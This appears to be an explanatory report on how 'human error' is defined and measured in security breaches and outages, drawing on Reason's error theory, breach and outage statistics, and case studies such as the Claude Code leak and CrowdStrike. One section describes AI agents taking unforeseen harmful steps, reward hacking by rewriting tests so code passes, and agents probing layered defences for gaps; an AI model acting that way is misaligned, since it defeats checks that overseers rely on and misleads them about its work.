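# Human Error in Software and Security Incidents, and Whether It Should Frame AI Safety

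## What does it mean to say that human error caused an incident?

Human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended, or from what the task or procedure required. Companies often attribute data leaks and service outages to human error, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now do the same. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did so on March 31, 2026, after a debugging file in a routine update gave the public access to about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

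The spokesperson said that the fault lay in how staff packaged the release, that a person's error caused it, and that it was not a security breach. The spokesperson did not say what the person did or which check should have caught the file, and others have offered different explanations. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that a manual deployment step should have been better automated, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, suspected that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Futurism's *Agent Leak* asked whether an AI system had a part in the events before the leak, which also remains unclear. "Human error" could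 describe a forgotten step, a deliberate shortcut or a badly designed procedure, and each would need a different fix.

### Incidents, breaches and outages

Whether the leak was a breach depends on the definition. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, by the telecommunications company Verizon, defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident that results in the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, not just its potential exposure. Neither definition requires an attacker. The report sorts the actions behind incidents into seven categories: error, hacking, malware, social attacks, misuse, physical actions and environmental events. Its examples of a "threat actor" include an employee who leaves sensitive documents in a seat-back pocket.

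By that standard the Claude Code leak looks like a breach, since outsiders had copied the code within hours. IBM's *What is a data breach?* notes that people often use "breach" and "cyberattack" interchangeably, and Anthropic's denial makes better sense in that everyday usage, since nobody had broken in. The spokesperson's contrast between human error and a security breach holds only if a breach means an intrusion, whereas Verizon's analysts treat error as one way a breach can happen.

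An outage is a period in which a service is unavailable or fails for many of its users. It can happen without an attack or any disclosure of data. On November 18, 2025, visitors to many websites saw error pages because the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for other firms, was failing. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive traced the failure to a change to a database's permissions and ruled out malicious activity (Prince, 2025). An account like this, written after an event to explain it, is called a postmortem.

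Changes like these reach users through a release process, which is the series of steps a company follows to build, test, approve and deploy a change to software, its configuration or an AI model. Many companies include a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small share of systems first so that the company can catch a fault before it reaches all of them. A "release packaging issue" is a failure somewhere in this process.

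### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have no single definition of human error. The most familiar classification comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he sorted errors by what the person intended. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person meant to act but the action did not go as planned, the error was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but missed its goal, the plan was inadequate and the error was a mistake.

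A slip is a failure of attention while carrying out an action. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) gives the example of a typing error in source code. The outage of February 6, 2025, which Cloudflare (2025) attributed to "human error and insufficient validation safeguards", may also have been a slip. An employee responding to a complaint about a phishing site hosted on the company's storage service disabled the gateway to the whole service, and operations on it failed for 59 minutes. This was a slip if the employee meant to use a control that blocked only that site and chose the wrong one, but a mistake if the employee believed the chosen control would affect only that site. The log of commands would look the same in both cases, so outsiders can seldom classify an error with confidence.

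Lapses are failures of memory, such as calling a program's function by a wrongly remembered name. A lapse may have caused an outage at Cloudflare on March 21, 2025, when engineers had not deployed new credentials to the live storage gateway. Cloudflare (2025) again cited human error and said the outage lasted longer because staff could not readily see which credentials the gateway was using. The omission alone does not prove a lapse because, as Reason pointed out, a person can leave out a step when forming the plan, while holding it in memory, during the action itself, or by failing to notice the gap when checking progress. He expected omissions to be the most common errors because they can arise in so many ways.

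In a mistake, people carry out their plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. The standard software example is a badly designed algorithm. On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare changed how its network managed customers' internet addresses, and the change withdrew some of the routes by which traffic reached those customers (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). If the engineers made the change as designed, their error was in the design. Reason further divided mistakes by whether the situation is familiar. In a familiar situation, people may misapply a good rule, apply a bad one or fail to apply a good one. In a new situation, they have no rule to draw on and must work out a solution as they go, which he considered highly error-prone.

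Violations are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure, usually without intent to do harm. *OntoPret* (2025), a paper on how machines might interpret human behaviour, gives procedural shortcuts as the typical case. An employee who pastes company source code into an AI service that the employer has not approved commits a violation. Verizon found that 67% of users who accessed AI services from company devices used accounts outside the company's control, and that source code was the type of data they most often submitted. Violations count as human error in the broad sense because they depart from what procedure required, but they do not respond to the same remedies as slips. For example, a person in a hurry may switch off an automatic check that could stop a typing error.

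### Active failures and latent conditions

All four types describe one person's act. Reason's larger contribution was to ask what made the act likely and what let it do damage. In *Human error* (Reason, 2000), he distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually immediate and short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures built into the system earlier, and they may go unnoticed for years. Some, such as time pressure, understaffing and poor equipment, make errors more likely. Others, such as an untrusted alarm or an unworkable procedure, leave lasting gaps in the defences.

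James Reason pictured the defences of a hazardous system as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Each slice is a layer of protection with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice blocks the hazard. An accident happens when holes in every layer briefly line up and a hazard passes through. For a software company, the slices might be a colleague's review of the change, automated tests, a check on the contents of the finished package, and a staged rollout.

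In the Claude Code leak, the active failure was whatever somebody did or failed to do that day. The latent conditions were the manual step, which gave a person the chance to make a mistake, and the lack of a later check that could stop the file. The spokesperson's sentence did not separate the failure from the conditions. ITPro reported that Cherny's team responded by changing the automation, which addressed the conditions more than the person. The team had reason to focus on the conditions, because Reason had argued that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is at work. An early version of the same tool had also exposed its code in February 2025, in what Nolan described as a similar breach.

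The share of causes attributed to people can change a great deal depending on whether the count includes everyone involved or only the operators. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) draws on an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had identified 387 root causes, of which 52% were human performance problems, 33% were design deficiencies and 7% were manufacturing deficiencies. Reason added the three together, since people also design and manufacture equipment, and concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made. Only about 8% had begun with the plants' operators.

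### Four claims in one phrase

"Human error caused the incident" can carry any of four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

The weakest meaning of "human error caused the incident" is that a person was involved. This is true of almost every failure of a system that people design, build and run, so it does little to distinguish one incident from another.

A stronger claim is that a person's error was necessary, meaning that the incident would not have happened if the person had acted correctly. Investigators can often establish this. But it does not single out the person, because other conditions are necessary too. Reason described the causes of major accidents as "each one necessary but singly insufficient". At Chernobyl in 1986, an operator manipulated a control wrongly. Reason judged this slip a necessary part of the chain that led to the explosion, but far from enough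 to cause it. A more careful employee would have prevented Cloudflare's outage of February 2025, but so, presumably, would a safeguard that blocked the shutdown of a live service.

To call the error the main cause is to rank it above the other contributing factors, meaning the conditions that helped to produce the incident. Investigators have to supply that ranking because the test of necessity cannot. They do so partly by choosing where to stop, since the root cause is the factor at which they end the inquiry and to which they attribute the incident. The ranking also depends on their theory of accidents. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the theory's assumptions shape the procedure and therefore the results. The review contrasts Reason's layers with the domino model of the 1930s, which represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes,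 four of which mainly concern the person. An investigator who starts from the domino model is likely to end the inquiry at a person. According to SC Media, Cloudflare's staff named human error in February's outage, then ranked the factors and put failures of system-level controls "first and foremost", ahead of operator training.

The last claim is that the person is to blame. This moral judgement depends on what the person knew, intended and could reasonably have done. Reason cited a finding from aviation maintenance that some 90% of quality lapses were blameless. He also warned of a false symmetry, in which managers, journalists and lawyers assume that a terrible outcome must have had a monstrous blunder behind it, when the act may have been an everyday slip. He still considered some acts egregious, and he wanted organisations to agree on where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy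 conduct, partly because people who expect punishment stop reporting their errors. Even if the employee is blameless, the managers who designed or tolerated the procedure may deserve criticism.

Cherny publicly separated these claims. He accepted that somebody had erred ("mistakes happen"), denied that an incident is ever "an individual's fault", and attributed the cause to "the process, the culture, or the infra" (infrastructure). His account is consistent with the spokesperson's if "caused by human error" means that an error was necessary for the incident, but not if it means that the error was the main cause.

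### When an AI model also acts

Reason's questions assume that the one who acts is a person, which makes them harder to apply when an AI agent is involved. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and it chooses many of those steps without asking anybody. An engineer can give an agent a sensible instruction, exactly as planned, and the agent can still take a harmful step that the engineer neither ordered nor foresaw.

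Researchers describe some of these failures in terms of the model's behaviour. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not want. Reward hacking means that a model scores well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was meant to elicit. For example, a model asked to fix a faulty program might rewrite the tests so that the program passes. People may have contributed to such an outcome by choosing a poor measure, granting too much access or leaving a gap in the sandbox. In Reason's terms, these would be latent conditions.

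Even in ordinary software work, it is no longer easy to separate what a person did from what a machine did. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a member of the Claude Code team writes that Claude assists with all of the team's proposed code changes, so asking "Who made this change?" is "no longer sufficient". The writer was discussing how engineers find out why code looks as it does, not blame, but an investigator trying to decide who made an error in that code faces the same difficulty.

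One view is that AI failures are mostly failures of human process. People choose the training data and the measures of success, decide what an agent may touch, build the sandbox and approve the release. A model has only the access that somebody granted or failed to close off, and its unwanted behaviour results from how its developers trained and tested it. Supporters of this view can point to other hazardous industries, where organisations became safer over decades by finding and repairing latent conditions. They can also argue that talk of a machine's intentions lets the company that deployed it escape responsibility.

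The opposing view is that this description, even where it is accurate, understates the risk from capable systems. In the Swiss cheese model, the holes in the layers of defense line up by chance, but a capable agent pursuing a goal may search for a way through, try one layer after another and find gaps that no reviewer had imagined. Developers may also follow the best available procedure and still produce a misaligned model, because nobody yet knows how to specify or verify everything a model learns. On this view, the term "human error" suggests a known kind of fault with a known kind of remedy, and draws attention away from what the system was able and disposed to do.

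Both sides can agree that people built the system and that somebody could have prevented a given incident. They disagree about how much danger would remain if everyone involved had followed sound procedure. Those who favour the process explanation expect little danger to remain, while their opponents expect a substantial amount, and expect it to grow as the systems become more capable.

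## How many security breaches involve human error?

According to Verizon's 2026 report, people unintentionally contributed to 62% of data breaches, but only 8% of breaches fell into Verizon's "Miscellaneous Errors" category. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches that took place in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025.

The 62% covers every breach with a "human element", including those where an attacker deceived somebody, while the 8% covers only breaches where a mistake itself let the data out. Most of these mistakes are mundane, such as sending data to the wrong recipient, often by email or in a mass mailing (misdelivery), putting a database on the internet without access controls (misconfiguration), or placing private data on a public server (publishing error). The Claude Code leak was close to a publishing error.

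### What the human element contains

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* acknowledges that every breach involves humans to some degree, since people wrote the vulnerable software. But it counts a breach towards the larger figure only if a person was a "gating factor", meaning that the breach could not have progressed unless somebody in the organisation unintentionally clicked on an email, picked up the phone, visited a website or otherwise took part. It contrasts these breaches with attacks carried out entirely by automated tools. A person can be a gating factor without having done anything wrong.

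In that edition, 60% of breaches involved the human element, which the analysts divided into four components. DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributes data to the report, listed them as credential abuse (32% of breaches), social actions (23%), errors (14%) and malware interaction (7%). These add up to 76% because one breach can have several components, as when a phishing email captures a password and the attacker then logs in with it. Errors seldom overlap with the other components, so in about 46% of breaches, or roughly three-quarters of those involving the human element, an attacker had exploited a person or a person's login.

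Credential abuse is an attacker's use of a stolen or guessed login, and investigators often do not know how the attacker got it. It might have come from a phishing email, malware on an employee's home computer or an earlier breach at another company. Verizon examined computers infected with password-stealing malware and found that 46% of those holding corporate logins were not managed by the employer. An employee who signed in from such a device may have broken a rule, or the employer may not have had one. A stolen password is much less useful if the account requires a second proof of identity. In 2026 Verizon traced many of the year's best-known cloud breaches to the lack of that second check, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. In those cases, the human error could just as well be an administrator's omission as something the password's owner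 did.

Social actions can also be hard to classify as human error. In pretexting, an attacker uses an invented situation to deceive the victim, often by phone. A help-desk worker who resets a password for a convincing caller may be following the procedure exactly. If so, the worker has made no error, and the weakness is in the procedure. Verizon's advice on pretexting fits this reading, as it favors business rules suited to each role over the usual training to spot suspicious emails.

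Retellings tend to omit these distinctions. RCR Wireless News' *Seven takeaways from Verizon's latest cybersecurity report* (2025) attributed the 60% to "social engineering, misdelivery or other forms of human error". That is more than four times the share of breaches that Verizon's analysts classed as errors.

### Five percentages for one set of breaches

The share of breaches that involve human error depends on the definition, even within a single year's data. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* analysed 10,626 breaches from November 2022 to October 2023. Under the company's old formula, which included malicious insiders, 76% of them involved the human element. Verizon excluded those insiders and published 68%, then lowered the figure to 61% a year later because it had wrongly counted some automated ransomware attacks as social actions. Errors of any kind appeared in 28%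 of the breaches, but only 25% were in the Miscellaneous Errors group, because Verizon files some errors, such as lost laptops, elsewhere.

Readers who compare editions without noticing the revision will mistake it for a real decline. ClearanceJobs (2025), a careers site for people with US security clearances, reported that the share of breaches involving the human element had fallen from 68% to 60%. On the corrected figures, it had fallen by one percentage point, which Verizon treated as no real change.

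Verizon said it removed malicious insiders from the measure because the security industry usually presented the human element as an opportunity for awareness training, and training could not be expected to reform an employee who meant to steal. The figure was therefore an estimate of how many breaches better-prepared staff might help to prevent. It may be too high even for that purpose. In the 2025 edition's data on simulated phishing, which DomainTools quotes, recently trained users reported about 21% of the emails, compared with a base rate of 5%, but each round of training reduced clicking by only about 5% in relative terms.

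*Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), published by the SANS Institute, which sells security-awareness training, cited the 68% figure to support its claim that people "represent the greatest risk to an organization". The figure cannot establish that ranking because it does not compare the human contribution with other contributing factors.

### Why the share of errors fell

Miscellaneous Errors made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition of Verizon's report, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Verizon attributed the first drop mainly to a change in the organisations that supplied the data, and rejected the explanation that employees had become more careful.

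The contributors to Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report include police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers, and each sees a different selection of breaches. A company is likely to hire forensic investigators when a criminal is inside its network, but not when a clerk has posted a letter to the wrong address. Mistakes like the clerk's can still enter the data if the law requires companies to report breaches to an authority. Several bodies that receive these reports began contributing to the 2024 edition, and the share of breaches involving errors rose to 28%. Verizon's analysts said this confirmed their suspicion that errors were more common than they had appeared from press coverage and incident-response work.

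Ordinary users accounted for 87% of errors in the 2024 edition, up from 20% a year earlier, while system administrators' share fell from 46% to 11%. Verizon attributed this largely to a rise in misdelivery, since anyone can send an email to the wrong person but it usually takes an administrator to misconfigure a server. Healthcare and public administration recorded the most errors, which the analysts thought understandable given those sectors' reporting requirements.

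The fall from 12% to 8% had a different cause, a change in the mix of breaches Verizon collected. Ransomware gangs publish the names of their victims, so analysts can collect those cases in large numbers. For the 2025 edition, Verizon used only a sample of the available ransomware data so that it wouldn't overwhelm the rest of the dataset. For 2026, Verizon expanded its bulk collection from ransomware activity and from major extortion and espionage campaigns. The dataset grew from 12,195 breaches to 22,624, and about 6,500 of the additional 10,400 were system intrusions, the category that contains most ransomware attacks.

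The number of breaches in the Miscellaneous Errors group rose by a fifth, from 1,449 to 1,750, but the group's share of all breaches fell by a third. If the total had stayed at the 2025 level, those 1,750 breaches would have made up 14% of it. Verizon's margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for its breach figures covers only chance variation in a sample, not changes in who reports breaches or how the analysts collect them.

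Even a complete count of breaches would not measure harm, because each breach counts once regardless of its severity. A letter delivered to the wrong patient counts as much as the April 2025 ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer, which cost about £300 million according to an estimate Verizon cites.

The same administrator's mistake can also be categorized differently depending on who finds it first. If a security researcher discovers an exposed database and reports it, the breach counts as an error. Verizon notes that if a criminal finds the same database and steals the contents, the breach may count as hacking.

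### Is a late patch a human error?

In the 2026 edition, attackers most often got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities, at 31%, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse, previously the most common method, fell to 13%, partly because the analysts had begun to count pretexting separately. Verizon's web page for the report describes attackers as moving "from tricking people to exploiting systems".

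Yet the share of breaches involving the human element did not fall. The 31% covers only the first step of a breach, while the human element can enter at any stage. Credential abuse, for example, was the first step in 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%. The analysts also exclude errors and insider misuse before comparing first steps, so the 31% is not a share of all breaches.

Whether these attacks involve human error depends partly on whether failing to install a patch, the software update that closes a vulnerability, counts as an error. Verizon defines an error as anything "done (or left undone) incorrectly or inadvertently", which could include leaving a patch uninstalled. Many organisations had plenty of time to install patches. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Of those with recorded attacks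 over the past year, nearly half were attacked almost every day, and 80% of these frequently attacked vulnerabilities had entered the public register before 2024. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's briefing for executives, compares an unpatched system to a broken lock that nobody repaired. It treats the problem as one of operational discipline, which phishing training cannot solve.

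But organisations cannot always patch a flaw before attackers use it. According to Verizon's review of the year, attackers used 29% of the catalogued vulnerabilities before anybody had publicly disclosed them, when organisations had no way of knowing about them. Even where a patch exists, staff may have more work than they can do. The median organisation had 16 catalogued vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

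The analysts followed individual vulnerabilities over four years and found that between 60% and 70% were still open a week after detection, whatever the year, the volume or the maturity of the organisation. They suggested that this might be close to a practical limit on the speed of patching. If so, a vulnerability that has been open for ten days is weak evidence of neglect, while one that has been open for two years is much stronger evidence.

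Reason's categories help here, but they require details that the statistics lack. Verizon records all of the following cases as hacking. An administrator who forgot a scheduled update had a lapse, while a manager who knowingly postponed it against company policy committed a violation. If the policy allowed 60 days, or the team had more updates than it could install, the weakness was a latent condition, and perhaps nobody at the point of operation erred.

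The decision has a large effect on the total. The 31% applies to about 20,000 breaches, which gives roughly 6,200 cases, or 27% of the full dataset. If all of these were counted as having a human element, and none had been already, the overall share would rise from 62% to 89%. The true figure would be lower because some were already counted. Still, a broad enough definition of human error can cover almost any breach, which helps explain the most famous statistic on the subject.

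### Where the 95% and the 88% come from

The claim that human error causes 95% of breaches goes back to IBM's 2014 *Cyber Security Intelligence Index*, which described human error as a "contributing factor" in 95% of the incidents IBM investigated. People who repeated the number often called human error the cause. Since one incident can have several contributing factors, their percentages could add up to far more than 100%.

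IBM's later work gives a much lower figure because it assigns each breach a single cause. Its 2025 report on the cost of data breaches attributed 51% of breaches to malicious attacks, 26% to human error and 23% to IT failures, which add up to 100%. A breach that began when an employee clicked on a criminal's link would presumably count as a malicious attack. The 95% figure from 2014 included every case in which error played any part, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that people became more careful.

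Another popular figure, 88%, comes from research by Tessian, a company that sold email-security software, and Jeff Hancock, a professor at Stanford University. People usually quote it as the share of breaches "caused by" human error, which is a stronger claim than IBM made in 2014. The research included a survey of employees about mistakes at work. Such a survey can measure how often people remember making mistakes, but not what share of breaches those mistakes caused, because most mistakes don't lead to a breach and employees don't notice many of the events that start one.

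Most of the organisations behind these numbers have a commercial interest in them. Tessian sold software meant to catch dangerous or misdirected emails, SANS sells training, and IBM and Verizon sell security services. This does not make their figures false, and Verizon publishes the small numbers along with the large one and describes its own biases at length. But a company that sells training has an obvious reason to quote the human element figure rather than the share of errors.

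### In what sense is human error dominant?

The figures differ mainly in what they count:

| Source | What it counts | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2014 | Human error as a contributing factor | Incidents IBM investigated | 95% |
| Verizon, 2024 edition | Human element, without malicious insiders | 10,626 breaches | 68%, later corrected to 61% |
| Verizon, 2024 edition | Errors of any kind | 10,626 breaches | 28% |
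| Verizon, 2025 edition | Human element | 12,195 breaches | 60% |
| DomainTools, from the 2025 edition | Errors within the human element | 10,798 breaches | 14% |
| IBM, 2025 | Human error as the single cause | Organisations that had a breach | 26% |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | Human element | More than 22,000 breaches | 62% |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | Miscellaneous Errors group | More than 22,000 breaches | 8% |

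Most recorded breaches required some unintended human action. This is a weaker claim than the usual headline, because it includes people who were deceived and people whose passwords were stolen. When analysts count only mistakes, or choose a single cause for each breach, human error accounts for 8% to 28% of breaches, and deliberate attacks account for more.

The low end of that range probably understates how often people disclose data by mistake, because small accidental disclosures are easy to miss unless a law requires someone to report them. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, advertise their attacks.

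## How often do software failures begin with a faulty change or release?

Breach statistics leave out most outages. Google's engineers estimated that roughly 70% of outages were due to changes in a live system, meaning new software or settings on computers that customers were already using. Other researchers have found smaller shares, partly because they counted different things.

### What each step of a release should catch

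A change to software typically passes through six steps. The order varies, and many companies review code before they build it.

| Step | What happens | Mistake it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Build | A tool turns source code into a program that computers can run | Code that is incomplete or does not fit together |
| Package | A tool gathers the files that users will receive | A missing file, or one that should have stayed inside the company |
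| Test | Engineers run the program on inputs for which they know the right result | Code that does not do what its author intended |
| Review | A colleague reads the change | A plan that was wrong from the start |
| Staged rollout | The company releases the change to a few systems and watches them | A fault that appears only in real use |
| Rollback | Engineers restore the previous version | None, but it shortens the damage from a mistake that got through |

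Tests are good at catching slips such as typing errors, but worse at catching mistakes in Reason's sense, because an engineer who misunderstood the task will probably write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. A reviewer who understands the task differently is more likely to notice it. New AI models go through similar steps, although a model's behaviour is harder to test.

Some faults appear only when real customers use the software. Hilton (2017), an engineer at Google, wrote that the company had seen so many outages after releases that it assumed every new release might contain bugs.

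Staged rollouts should catch such bugs early, but the engineer Lorin Hochstein warns that a slow rollout can hide a problem or make it harder to detect (summarised in the engineering newsletter SRE Weekly, *Issue #496*). If a change breaks 1% of systems, for example, the extra errors may look like ordinary variation.

Many changes also skip some of these steps because they alter only the configuration, the settings and data that a program reads while it runs. Such changes can seem less risky because nobody has to build a new program. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends staged rollouts for changes to configuration as well as to code. It also recommends that a program check whether new settings make sense and, if they don't, keep using the old ones until a person approves the new ones.

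### What the outage studies counted

Jim Gray was a computer scientist at Tandem Computers, which made machines that could keep running when a part failed. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) examines 166 failures reported to the company over seven months, across more than 2,000 systems. Gray excluded new products with recurring faults and systems without duplicate disks, which left 107 failures. System administration accounted for 42% of these, software 25%, hardware 18%, and environmental problems such as power cuts 14%. Maintenance was the largest part of administration, at 25% of the 107 failures.

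Gray attributed a failure to maintenance if it happened while somebody was maintaining the system or adding equipment or software to it. Sometimes the person had clearly typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong part, but the evidence was usually circumstantial, so Gray did not establish that a person had erred in every case. He probably undercounted operator errors, however, because operators were less likely to report failures they had caused.

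*NonStop Trends and Wins* (2025), an article about the computer line that Tandem began, repeats Gray's percentages but describes the leading cause as "what he termed Administration, but we can say human error". However, for most of the maintenance failures, Gray had shown only that maintenance was under way when the system stopped.

Gray's data do show that change was risky. New products with recurring faults caused about a third of reported failures, and together with maintenance they accounted for roughly half. But leaving a system alone was risky too. An earlier Tandem study had found that many outages came from known bugs whose fixes were available but not installed. Gray summed up the conflicting advice as "never change it and change it ASAP!" Organisations face the same dilemma with the security patches that Verizon's analysts track.

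In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) examined failure records from three unnamed internet services: a web portal, a content-hosting company and a service whose users mostly read data. Operator error was the largest single cause of user-visible failures at the portal and the hosting company. At each of the three services, more than half of the operator errors behind such failures were configuration mistakes. Most operator errors happened during normal maintenance, when replacing hardware or upgrading software, and only a few happened during repairs of another fault.

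Hardware and software problems were more frequent than operator mistakes, but the services could usually hide them from users by switching to a spare. At the portal, 296 component failures led to only 40 service failures. An operator's mistake was harder to hide because it often affected a file on which the whole service depended, so the spares failed too. The high share of operator error among service failures therefore reflected how the services were built as well as how carefully people worked.

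The third service fits this explanation. Its staff made fewer day-to-day changes, its software was simpler and better tested, and it had more spare machines. Network problems caused 76% of its failures. However, Oppenheimer and colleagues could not separate the effect of fewer changes from the effect of better software, because the service had only 21 failures.

Human error accounted for a much smaller share of failures in a larger study, *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016). The study used news stories and postmortems about 597 outages at 32 services, including Gmail, Facebook and Amazon's cloud, from 2009 to 2015. Upgrades were the most common known cause, at 16%, ahead of network failures and software bugs at 15% each and configuration problems at 10%. Human error accounted for 4%.

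That 4% depends heavily on a labelling rule. The researchers recorded only what their sources stated, so if a company blamed "a configuration problem", they labelled the outage as configuration, not human error. An operator could have entered the wrong setting, or a bug could have corrupted it. More than half of the errors they labelled as human involved an upgrade or a configuration.

One outage could also have several labels. In 2014, during an upgrade of Microsoft's Azure cloud, an operator enabled a setting for one type of storage although the tests had covered another, and the setting exposed a bug. Gunawi and colleagues counted this outage under upgrades, configuration, human error and bugs. Their percentages are shares of the 340 labels. About a third of the 242 outages with a known cause involved an upgrade, a configuration problem or both. The sources gave no cause for the other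 355 outages, so the true share could be quite different.

Google's 70% is the highest of these figures and the hardest to check. It comes from the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which presents it as the experience of Google's engineers and doesn't describe a sample. *Change Management*, a set of reading notes, repeats the figure. Google later published similar results in *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes triggered 31%, for a total of 68%. Hardware triggered 2%.

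Google's engineers record the trigger of an outage separately from its root cause. Beyer, Murphy and colleagues (2020) list the most common root causes in *サイトリライアビリティワークブック*, the Japanese edition of *The Site Reliability Workbook*. Software accounted for 41%, failures in the development process for 20%, the behaviour of complex systems for 17% and deployment planning for 7%. A release or a new configuration set off about two-thirds of the outages, but the engineers seldom identified poor rollout planning as the root cause. More often, the change activated a fault in the software.

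These figures cover only the outages for which one company wrote a postmortem. Still, *Incidents*, an engineer's review of outages elsewhere, also ranks changes as the trigger with the largest effect on customers. Configuration drift ranked second, with about a fifth of the effect. Drift, in which servers that should have the same settings gradually come to differ, is a latent condition in Reason's sense.

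### What data centre operators report

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centres, asks their operators about human error. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 92% of 220 respondents saw at least some contribution from human error, with 31% calling it a major contributor, 30% a moderate one and 31% a minor one.

The 92% is a share of respondents, not of outages. Respondents reported how far human error had contributed to any significant, serious or severe outage at their organisation over the past three years. An organisation with five outages, only one involving an error, could still count towards the 92%. Donnellan and colleagues describe human error as a contributing factor in nine out of ten outages, but the responses cannot establish that share.

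Uptime generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because the two are hard to separate. If a misconfigured update brings down a service, the problem may be a defect in the software, an incorrect change or a test that failed to detect either. If a backup generator doesn't start because of a maintenance error, operators usually record the outage as a power failure. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) makes a stronger claim, citing an Uptime press release on a slide that names human error as the leading cause of data centre outages, "85% by some estimates".

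The 2026 survey also suggests that software faults have overtaken faulty changes as a cause of outages in IT systems, but the gap is a single respondent. Of the 74 people who answered the question, 53% listed software or firmware faults among the most common causes and 51% listed configuration and change management. Each could choose up to three causes. Donnellan and colleagues interpret the result as a shift from operator errors towards faults in the software itself. For network outages, configuration and change management still came first, at 41%, although that share had fallen by nine percentage points in a year.

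Uptime's respondents also run buildings, and power was the most common primary cause of their most recent serious data centre outages, at 45%. Google's customers might never notice a power failure if another data centre took over the work. Changes are therefore the main cause of outages at companies that have already protected themselves against broken equipment, and matter less to an operator with one site and a faulty generator.

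When human error did contribute, the most common form was staff failing to follow procedures, which 59% of respondents selected. The list also included incorrect procedures, installation problems and staff shortages. In a separate Uptime survey, 87% of the 98 respondents with a recent serious outage thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. This is a judgement about the organisation, and it could be true even if no one on duty made an error.

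### Four failures in detail

The exposure of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 began when Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. According to The Hacker News, the package contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program users run to the readable code engineers wrote. Axios reported that this source map pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage.

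Inspecting the package and rejecting any file not on an approved list could have stopped the leak, and so could restricting who could download the archive. Paz, the LayerX researcher, told Nolan that large companies usually require several checks before a release, "like a vault requiring several keys to open". Anthropic denied that anybody had bypassed its safeguards, but this does not answer the criticism, because it would mean that the normal safeguards were in place and did not stop the file.

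The damage spread because a rollback cannot undo a leak. Anthropic withdrew the version, but one public copy of the code already had 82,000 forks, or further copies, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Criminals then offered fake versions of the leaked code that installed malware. A staged rollout would have helped little, since a single recipient could have published everything.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to its security software, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system. The update changed the data that the software uses to recognise attacks. Computers that received the update crashed, and many could not restart. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

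CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, traced the fault to a mismatch several months old. One part of the software expected 21 pieces of information, but another supplied only 20. No earlier update or test had used the twenty-first. The July update did, so the program tried to read memory it should not have. The automatic validator that checked each update also wrongly expected 21 pieces to be supplied, so it let the file pass.

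The most important missing check was a staged rollout. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program gradually and let customers delay installing them, but it sent this kind of data to everyone at once to protect them quickly against new attacks. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand, one at a time.

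Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 began with a reasonable change to database permissions, intended to make access to data more secure. The change also made more of the database visible to an existing query, which produced a file that Cloudflare's network used to recognise automated visitors. The query began to return duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The program that read the file had a fixed limit on the number of entries. When the file exceeded that limit, the program crashed instead of continuing with the old version.

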